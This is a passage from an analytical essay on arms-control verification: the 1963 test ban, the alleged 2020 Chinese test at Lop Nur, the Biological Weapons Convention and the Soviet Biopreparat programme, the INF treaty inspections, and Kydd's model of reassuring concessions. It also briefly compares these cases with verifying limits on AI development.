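The value of retaliation is less clear. In one such experiment, an opponent answered each penalty with an equal one and then began to make honest promises. At first, this opponent got more cooperation than one who had retaliated at a different level. The advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent no longer responded when someone exploited a promise. An opponent who had never retaliated did not do significantly worse.

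These results make Osgood's plan plausible for people who can see every move and lose only points. They provide little evidence about how it would work with a rival that can hide its actions, and the negotiators in Geneva were arguing about hidden nuclear tests.

### Telling bombs from earthquakes

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be away from the source. In most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations register a push and others a pull. This difference is clear when the signal is strong, but background noise can hide the first movement of a weak one. A source many kilometres down cannot be a bomb, because nobody can dig that deep, but many earthquakes are shallow. Weak earthquakes are also far more common than strong ones, with roughly ten times as many for each one-unit drop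 in magnitude.

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs agreed that a network of about 170 land stations, supported by inspections of doubtful events, could police a ban on explosions down to five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that October produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, and American officials concluded that the network's limit was nearer 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators took this for an excuse. Then the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a technique called decoupling, might shake the ground 300 times less than exploding the same bomb packed tightly in rock.

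The main dispute was over how many doubtful events inspectors could visit each year. The Americans began by asking for about 20 inspections on Soviet territory. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The Americans lowered their demand to seven early in 1963 and went no lower. Khrushchev later complained to the editor Norman Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections and then looked a fool. Cousins served as Kennedy's informal channel to Moscow, according to The Nation's *JFK’s Presidential Courage*.

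Suppose, for illustration, that 70 Soviet earthquakes a year could be mistaken for bomb tests, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that a visit always shows whether an event was a test. If Moscow hid one test among the earthquakes, seven inspections would find it 10 percent of the time and three would find it 4 percent of the time. If it hid ten, seven inspections would find at least one 62 percent of the time, and three would do so 33 percent of the time. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Either quota could deter a long programme of secret tests much more easily than a single test. Soviet leaders saw every visit as an opportunity for spying.

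### A narrower ban

Tests above ground or under water did not raise this difficulty. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris from an explosion in the air far outside the testing country's borders, and the sound of an underwater explosion carries across an ocean. The United States and Britain had offered a ban limited to these environments in August 1962, but the Soviet Union turned it down. According to the Hoover Institution, the Soviet government thought the Western powers had a technical advantage in underground testing. Both sides also saw that other countries could develop weapons by testing underground, which would make a partial ban less useful against the spread of nuclear weapons.

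Khrushchev accepted the narrower ban on 2 July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provided for no inspectors or international monitors, because each party could rely on its own national technical means to check compliance. The treaty also forbade underground tests that spread debris across a border, but this sometimes happened. The United States and the Soviet Union complained about each other's leaks, but neither withdrew.

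Testing increased after the treaty. The United States carried out about 330 tests before it and about 700 after it, all underground. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 before it, nearly all above ground, and almost 500 after it, underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout but did very little to slow weapons development. The New York Review of Books treated it as the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion", and pointed out that the talks on limiting missiles could have begun in 1963 instead of seven years later.

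### What caused the treaty

Two days before Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev had already agreed to receive American and British negotiators, and Kennedy announced the talks in the speech itself. Kennedy had also wanted a test ban from his first days in office, as Wenger and Gerber (1999) point out in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The Belfer Center account, which holds that Kennedy's halt to testing and the Soviet reply led directly to the treaty, therefore seems too simple. The speech could still have influenced Khrushchev's decision, three weeks later, to accept a ban he had refused the year before. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt.

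Other factors may also help explain the 1963 treaty. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, which can explain why they tried harder in 1963 than in 1961, but not why they settled on this particular ban. Public fear of fallout explains the choice better, since a ban on atmospheric tests removed the fallout but let the weapons programmes continue. Waging Nonviolence (2013) stresses the role of campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling. Both governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about China's programme, and Moscow worried about West Germany. But a complete ban would have served this aim better, and the partial ban did not stop China from testing its first bomb in October 1964.

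The concessions probably helped with the timing and tone, but they don't explain the treaty's contents well, which closely follow what each side could check alone. The 1958 moratorium is also evidence against the stronger claim for Osgood's method. It too was an exchange of unilateral, reciprocated halts, but it collapsed and left the two sides more suspicious than before.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

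The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, including underground ones. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. The CTBTO in Vienna, set up to monitor the treaty, runs a worldwide network with 307 of its 337 planned facilities in operation. According to the CTBTO (2026), this network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size that the scientists of 1958 hoped to police. The treaty therefore also bans small explosions that the network cannot reliably identify.

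The United States now accuses China of a test in this range. DiNanno (2026), an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Eleven days later, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). A station in Kazakhstan had picked up an event of magnitude 2.75 about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

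The CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small events that morning, 12 seconds apart and at estimated positions nearly 60 kilometres from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not determine their cause from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But its head of seismology told Brumfiel that the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and it could still be natural.

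In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of data for signals resembling those of past events in the wider region and found 30 events, all but one of them missing from the CTBTO's reviewed list. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had checked these automatic results, but they give an idea of how many faint signals a monitor has to sort through. According to Newsday, Yeaw maintained that the signal from Lop Nur looked like a single explosion and was not typical of mining. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that a large conventional explosion, or a permitted experiment with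 no chain reaction, could also have misled American analysts.

Decoupling also makes the size of an explosion uncertain. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a review by the US National Academies, which found that the greatest muffling on record, in salt, was by a factor of 70. In hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, the expected factor is 20 to 40, so a signal that looks like a ten-ton explosion could come from one of 200 to 400 tons. The difference matters because tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield devices, while larger ones can help improve warhead designs. Kitov points out that gas from a muffled explosion may still leak through cracks in the rock and reveal the test.

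China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and described it as a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026) repeated the denial. The published evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and each government can interpret it to fit what it already believes. Suppose the signal was three times as likely to appear if China had tested a bomb as if it had not. Someone who previously saw a 30 percent chance of a test should raise that estimate to 56 percent, while someone who started at 2 percent should raise it to about 6 percent.

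There is also no obvious response. DiNanno quoted Iklé on the importance of what happens after detection, and President Trump has said that the United States will test "on an equal basis" with other countries. But some of the experts in Brumfiel's report warn that Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new test than American scientists would, because China has carried out 45 tests and the United States over a thousand.

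Inspecting the site could provide better evidence, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. Yeaw said China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its Nevada site. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a 16-ton chemical explosion underground in Nevada to test ways of detecting muffled blasts. A week later Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* carried a CNN report that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, and that the Chinese had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed the visits, according to its article *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

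## The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise without verification

The 1963 test ban left out what the parties could not check from a distance. On 10 April 1972, the same three governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no such exclusions and no means of verification. According to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*, it was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 parties. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, violated it on an enormous scale.

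### A ban defined by purpose

The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Under the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each veto any resolution there.

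The convention has no list of forbidden organisms, because the same organism can serve medicine or war. Researchers need live anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and doctors inject botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries. To establish a violation, an inspector who finds a fermenter and a dangerous culture also needs evidence of what the staff meant to do with them. Even the quantity found is weak evidence, because a government can destroy its stock and quickly grow another. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have a trillion descendants in 20 hours.

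Britain's July 1969 proposal for the ban included no inspections. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee draft treaty*, Britain reasoned that inspections would have to be too intrusive for many states to accept, and still could not guarantee that nobody was producing germs in secret. The British draft did include a procedure, involving the UN Secretary-General, for complaints about the use of such weapons. The Soviet redraft of March 1971, on which the final treaty is based, had no such procedure (Hansard, 1971).

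The United States could accept a treaty without verification because it thought it had little to lose. In November 1969 President Nixon had renounced biological weapons whether or not anyone else did. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty, partly because it thought the controls inadequate, and China called the treaty a "sham". Fred Iklé testified for the Ford administration when it sought the Senate's consent in December 1974. Fourteen years earlier, he had warned that detecting violations deters nobody unless consequences follow. The treaty provided very little means of detecting violations or imposing consequences for them.

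### The programme behind the signature

Soviet leaders judged the military value of germs differently. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s prominent scientists persuaded the leadership that genetics could produce much better ones. Within about two years of signing the convention, the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made ordinary medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons research. The army and the agriculture ministry ran their own laboratories.

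The scientists developed anthrax that resisted several drugs, and agents meant to escape detection. Plans for all-out war included using plagues to kill the survivors of nuclear strikes on American cities, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, put the programme's peak at about 60,000 people, half of them in Biopreparat. His memoir, *Biohazard*, is an insider's account written after he had left for the United States, and nobody has published staff records to confirm the total. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, learned far more from interviews than from declassified records. "Tens of thousands" is therefore a safer estimate than any exact number. Even the low end of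 that range makes it the largest known biological weapons programme.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings, but the images could not show what people were growing inside.

### Sverdlovsk

News of one accident reached the outside world. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. In March 1980, during the first conference to review the convention, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurred in the region's livestock. Soviet doctors later reported 96 cases and 64 deaths,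 while some Western newspapers wrote of a thousand dead.

The American biologist Matthew Meselson thought the meat story plausible for most of the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. The autopsies showed damage typical of breathing in the spores, whereas eating contaminated meat mainly damages the gut.

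Meselson and colleagues published their findings in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and mapped where each had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Meat sold around a city would not have produced this pattern. The team estimated that the facility had released between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores.

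Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told a Russian newspaper in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. The Americans had been right, but establishing this took 13 years, the collapse of the Soviet state and the work of two brave pathologists. During that time Washington never lodged a formal complaint, which Moscow could have vetoed. Some Russian officials have since returned to the claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

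### Suspicion in both capitals

Many people who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had thought the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence had encouraged them to think so. In the late 1960s Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States, passed Moscow false reports of a hidden American germ weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and Cold War historian, described the operation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States never ended its programme. If so, Nixon's public renunciation would have looked like a cover story.

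The deception probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, which had its own scientific and military sponsors. It was also convenient for Soviet weapons scientists to recall later that they had believed the Americans were cheating. The best evidence that some did believe it comes from a Soviet delegation's visit to American sites in December 1991, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the old American programme. Alibek, a member of the delegation, had expected to find weapons work and found none. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the Americans were cheating. He left the country the next year.

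Without such visits, secrecy fed suspicion on both sides. If a government thinks a rival is twice as likely to close a laboratory when making weapons as when only preparing its defences, seeing a closed laboratory raises a 50 percent suspicion to 67 percent. The rival can reason in the same way when it sees the new precautions that follow. Finding no weapons does little to reduce suspicion, since a competent cheat would hide them.

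Defensive work can also look like offensive work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available parts. Officials said they were studying what an enemy could do, and the plant had made only harmless microbes. The United States had not mentioned these projects in the annual declarations that parties exchange to build confidence. Few people in Washington would have accepted the same explanation if an American satellite had found such a plant in Siberia.

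### Visits without agreed rules

The first exchange of visits began in January 1991, when American and British experts went to four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing explosions and far more production equipment than the declared work seemed to need. Their hosts had an innocent explanation for each item. The visitors went home convinced that the programme was offensive, but they could not have proved it to a doubter.

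In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open civilian biological sites to one another at short notice, and military ones later. American and British teams visited more Russian plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to Britain and the United States in return. The Russians visited a plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. They treated the remaining wartime equipment as grounds for suspicion.

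The United States, Britain and Russia never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, the sites that mattered most, and their arrangement for mutual visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. After the visits, the Americans and British were still unsure whether the Russian programme had ended, and American drug companies strongly disliked foreign inspectors. The US government still assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

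### The rejected protocol

Iraq's defeat in 1991 drew attention to its biological weapons programme and to the convention's lack of verification. Government experts evaluated 21 possible verification measures, and negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to write a binding protocol. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) reports that the last full draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed words. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then wrote a compromise text under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept short visits to them, and allow investigations when another party suspected a violation.

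The United States rejected the composite protocol text on 25 July 2001. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had by then spoken in favour of using the text. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported at the time that Washington also rejected the idea of any binding protocol. Without the United States, the talks collapsed.

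The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger defence and business secrets (Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). A hypothetical example illustrates the first objection. Suppose the world has 5,000 suitable sites and five of them hide weapons work. If a visit exposes half of the guilty sites and wrongly casts suspicion on 5 percent of the innocent ones, visiting every site would catch two or three cheats and put about 250 honest laboratories under suspicion. A cheating state could also leave its secret site undeclared, or pass a visit and use the result as proof of innocence.

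False accusations are damaging. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others concluded that the yellow spots were wild bee droppings, and most scientists now agree, but the United States never withdrew the accusation.

The protocol's defenders replied that a suspicious visit would lead to more questions rather than a verdict, and that a cheating state would have to keep its records, staff and equipment consistent with a false story for years. If each visit has only a 10 percent chance of exposing weapons work, a programme at a single site will probably survive one visit, but a programme spread over 20 sites has an 88 percent chance of being exposed by the time inspectors have visited them all. The protocol would therefore have been much better at catching another Biopreparat than a small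 team in one building.

By 2001, the Chemical Weapons Convention had brought inspectors into chemical plants for four years, under rules that let the hosts protect their secrets by covering up anything irrelevant to the inspection. Revill and colleagues cite a former weapons inspector who explained the difference between the two industries by saying that the chemical industry felt some historical guilt about its part in making weapons, while the drug industry did not. James Leonard, who had negotiated the 1972 treaty for the United States, testified at the same hearing as Mahley (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). He told Congress that even this imperfect protocol would make the country safer.

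Leonard had the better case, provided that governments treated a clean visit as weak evidence. Mahley was right that the protocol could not strictly verify compliance, and most Western delegations had quietly stopped using the word "verification". But the alternative was the existing treaty, which provided for no visits at all. Other major powers also shared some of the United States' worries, and several states wanted to reopen the chairman's text, so the United States was not the only obstacle.

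The one remaining remedy, a complaint to the Security Council, has proved as weak as it looked in 1972. Russia became the first party to use it in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### The proposal of 2025 and the talks of 2026

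On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after 24 years of American opposition. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged other governments to use the opening without dwelling on the details.

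The proposal came without details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan. On 15 December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, who accused China of a secret nuclear test two months later, suggested there that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He said it could also "possibly support eventual verification measures", but proposed none. The panel sidestepped questions about how to keep such a system reliable and trusted.

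AI might well find patterns in shipping records, scientific papers and genetic data that human analysts would miss. But it would still need data that governments have not agreed to provide, and a rival would have to trust whoever built it. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

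The parties have been negotiating how to strengthen the convention since their 2022 conference. By the end of their August 2026 session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and a further working group on compliance and verification. Even if states adopted the whole draft, it would lead to more talks about verification without creating inspectors. In August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, and Iran and Russia have raised other objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). States also remain far apart on controls over exports of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological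 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. It decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A review conference is due in 2027.

### How far AI resembles biology

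AI development has several of the features that made the convention hard to verify. The same model can help a chemist find a drug or a poison, and the same data centre can train a harmless system or a dangerous one. The two kinds of training look alike from outside. The forbidden product can also be very small. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores escaped at Sverdlovsk, and a finished model is a set of files that fits on a few disks and, like a bacterial culture, is easy to copy.

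Training the most advanced AI models, however, should be easier to monitor than growing germs. Bacteria grow in cheap broth and in equipment that any brewery can buy, whereas a leading AI developer needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make, and buildings with the power supply of a town. Inspectors could count the chips and track them from the factory, and satellites can find the largest buildings. This advantage applies mainly to training at the largest scale, since a finished model can run on far fewer chips.

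## The 1987 missile treaty: inspection between enemies

The Soviet government let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories while Biopreparat was still hiding its laboratories. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The main Soviet one was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had responded to it in 1983 by starting to deploy the main American ones, the Pershing II and a cruise missile. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692.

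### How the inspections worked

The two governments began by exchanging lists that gave the number and location of every missile and launcher on 1 November 1987, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Each side updated its figures every six months, gave 30 days' notice before it started destroying missiles, and reported each movement within 48 hours of completing it. A missile found away from its listed location without a matching report would be evidence of cheating.

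Inspectors then checked the lists. These are the numbers of visits up to June 1994, from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994):

| Type of inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the lists at the start | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity | 100 | 27 |
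| Short-notice | Return to listed sites and look for banned missiles | 105 | 105 |

The United States carried out more inspections mainly because the Soviet Union had four times as many sites. Over the full 13 years, the United States carried out 540 and the other side 311, according to the American ambassador Steven Steiner in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the American total as 851, which is probably the joint total.

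Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10. The host had nine hours to bring a team of up to ten people to the site, and the team had 24 hours to inspect it. Inspectors could visit only sites on the lists. The United States had wanted the right to visit any suspicious place, but dropped the idea in 1987 once the Soviet side seemed willing to accept it. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

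The most unusual arrangement was permanent monitoring at one factory gate on each side. Up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors worked at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They watched the gates day and night but could not enter the factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that Votkinsk needed this monitoring because the plant still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage, canister and railcar were much like those of the banned SS-20, and the second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Americans therefore X-rayed the railcars to measure the second stage, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened.

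At missile bases, inspectors told SS-20s from SS-25s by measuring the neutrons coming from the closed canister, since an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one. If a reading differed from an agreed benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Both methods eased the transparency-security trade-off because they let inspectors check one fact about a missile the Soviet Union still relied on while revealing little else.

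The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials, who objected to how the Americans operated it, sent three missile railcars out of Votkinsk without letting the inspectors scan them. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Baker wanted a quick settlement partly because conservative critics could use the incident against the next treaties.

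### Why a ban was easier to check than a limit

Earlier missile agreements had set ceilings. A government has to count all of a rival's missiles to show that the rival has broken a ceiling, and mobile missiles can move during the count. Suppose a state may keep 500 missiles but secretly has 550, and that its rival's satellites have a 5 percent chance of spotting any given missile in a year. The rival will see 27 or 28 on average instead of 25, a difference too small to notice. If the treaty bans the missile altogether, a single sighting proves a violation, and the rival has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one of 50 hidden missiles.

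A ban also removes the legal activity that could hide illegal activity. Neither side could test the missiles or train crews to fire them, so a hidden stock would have become less reliable every year. This advantage shrinks when a permitted weapon looks like a banned one. Most of the elaborate inspection equipment at Votkinsk was there because the SS-25, which resembled a banned missile, was still legal.

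### Kydd's model of reassurance

The treaty required two governments that had recently expected the worst of each other to take a risk. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), modelled how a concession can make this possible. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) restates the model with simple payoffs. Each state is either a security-seeker, which prefers joint restraint to taking advantage of the other side, as in the assurance game, or an exploiter, which prefers to take advantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

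| Outcome | Payoff to a security-seeker | Payoff to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side restrains | 1 | 2 |
| Neither restrains | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side restrains | −1 | −1 |

Each state knows its own type but has only a prior belief about the other's. Suppose each believes there is a 1/4 chance that the other is a security-seeker. In a single round, restraint is worthwhile for a security-seeker only if that chance is at least 1/2, so two security-seekers would race.

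If the states first play a round with the same choices but different stakes, and only security-seekers restrain in it, a state that sees the other restrain can safely restrain in the main round. With first-round stakes 0.8 times those of the main round, a security-seeker that restrains has a 1/4 chance of getting 1.6 now and 2 later, and a 3/4 chance of losing 0.8, for an average of 0.30. Refusing gives it a 1/4 chance of getting 0.8 now and nothing later, for an average of 0.20, so it restrains.

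An exploiter could pretend, hoping to betray the other side when more is at stake. It would have a 1/4 chance of getting 0.8 now and 2 later, and a 3/4 chance of losing 0.8, which averages 0.10. By refusing, it takes its advantage immediately and averages 0.40. The exploiter therefore refuses, and the first round reveals which type each state is. Other stakes give different results:

| Stakes of the first round | Security-seeker restrains | Security-seeker refuses | Exploiter restrains | Exploiter refuses |
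|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

With a prior of 1/4, a concession distinguishes a security-seeker from an exploiter only if it is worth between 0.5 and 1 times what is at stake later. At 0.2 times, an exploiter gains by making the concession to pass as a security-seeker, so restraint proves nothing. Osgood's safe opening concessions have this problem. At 2 times, even a security-seeker won't take the risk.

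Kydd emphasised that a suitable concession exists however little the two sides trust each other. But with a prior of 1/10, the concession must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times the later stakes, and a government that can only guess at its rival's payoffs could easily miss such a narrow range. A state leading in AI would face the same difficulty if it offered to slow down.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money. As the model predicts, pairs of security-seekers cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the players were much more cautious than the states in Kydd's model. When the prior was 1/3, between 60 and 80 percent of such pairs failed to cooperate even with intermediate stakes.

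### Gorbachev's concessions

Some of Gorbachev's concessions would have been much harder for an exploiter to make than others. An exploiter might well have accepted the INF Treaty's unequal cuts, dramatic as they looked, because the Soviet Union kept about 10,000 warheads on long-range weapons, many of which could hit the same targets in Europe. Accepting inspection was better evidence of good faith, because inspection hurts a state that plans to cheat, while an honest one mainly gives up some secrecy. Soviet leaders had long treated inspection as spying, but by July 1987 they had agreed in principle to exchange data and let inspectors check missile stocks, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

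The troop withdrawals were even better evidence of Soviet intentions. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and pull six tank divisions out of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and that autumn Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A state planning to attack the West would have wanted to keep those tanks and allies, which it could not easily have recovered. Kydd gives these steps much of the credit for changing American minds.

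The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on economic weakness. They argued in a 2000 article that the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s while carrying an enormous military burden, and that retreat was the natural response. If so, the concessions are weaker evidence of peaceful intentions. In the example above, the exploiter gains 0.30 more by refusing than by restraining. If refusing also meant an arms bill of more than 0.30, the exploiter would restrain too, but only because it was short of money. Some officials in the Bush administration feared this in 1989, suspecting that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space before competing again.

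Economic weakness is a good explanation for why Soviet leaders wanted to compete less, but a weaker one for why they agreed to destroy missiles and host inspectors. Those concessions saved little money, and by American estimates Soviet military spending was still rising when Gorbachev signed the treaty. His predecessors had faced much the same economic decline, yet they walked out of the missile talks in 1983.

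Kydd's two types are also too simple for the Soviet Union of the 1980s. The government that opened Votkinsk to inspectors was still breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Its good behaviour over missiles was therefore a poor guide to what it did elsewhere.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The two governments also went ahead with the INF Treaty while arguing about another Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites had spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new missile-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one stood hundreds of kilometres inland and faced across Siberia. The United States called it a violation and suspected it could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space.

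Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. In a December 1986 note, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The note also records the explanations about space that Moscow had been giving the Americans, according to George Washington University, which published it. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, another internal Soviet paper published by the university, shows that officials were preparing a countercharge about a new American radar in Greenland.

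In August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was demolished (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). A Soviet negotiator said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and informally suggested that the two countries run it together (the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The Americans still insisted on demolition. Shevardnadze agreed in September 1989, and on 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, as big as an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the treaty.

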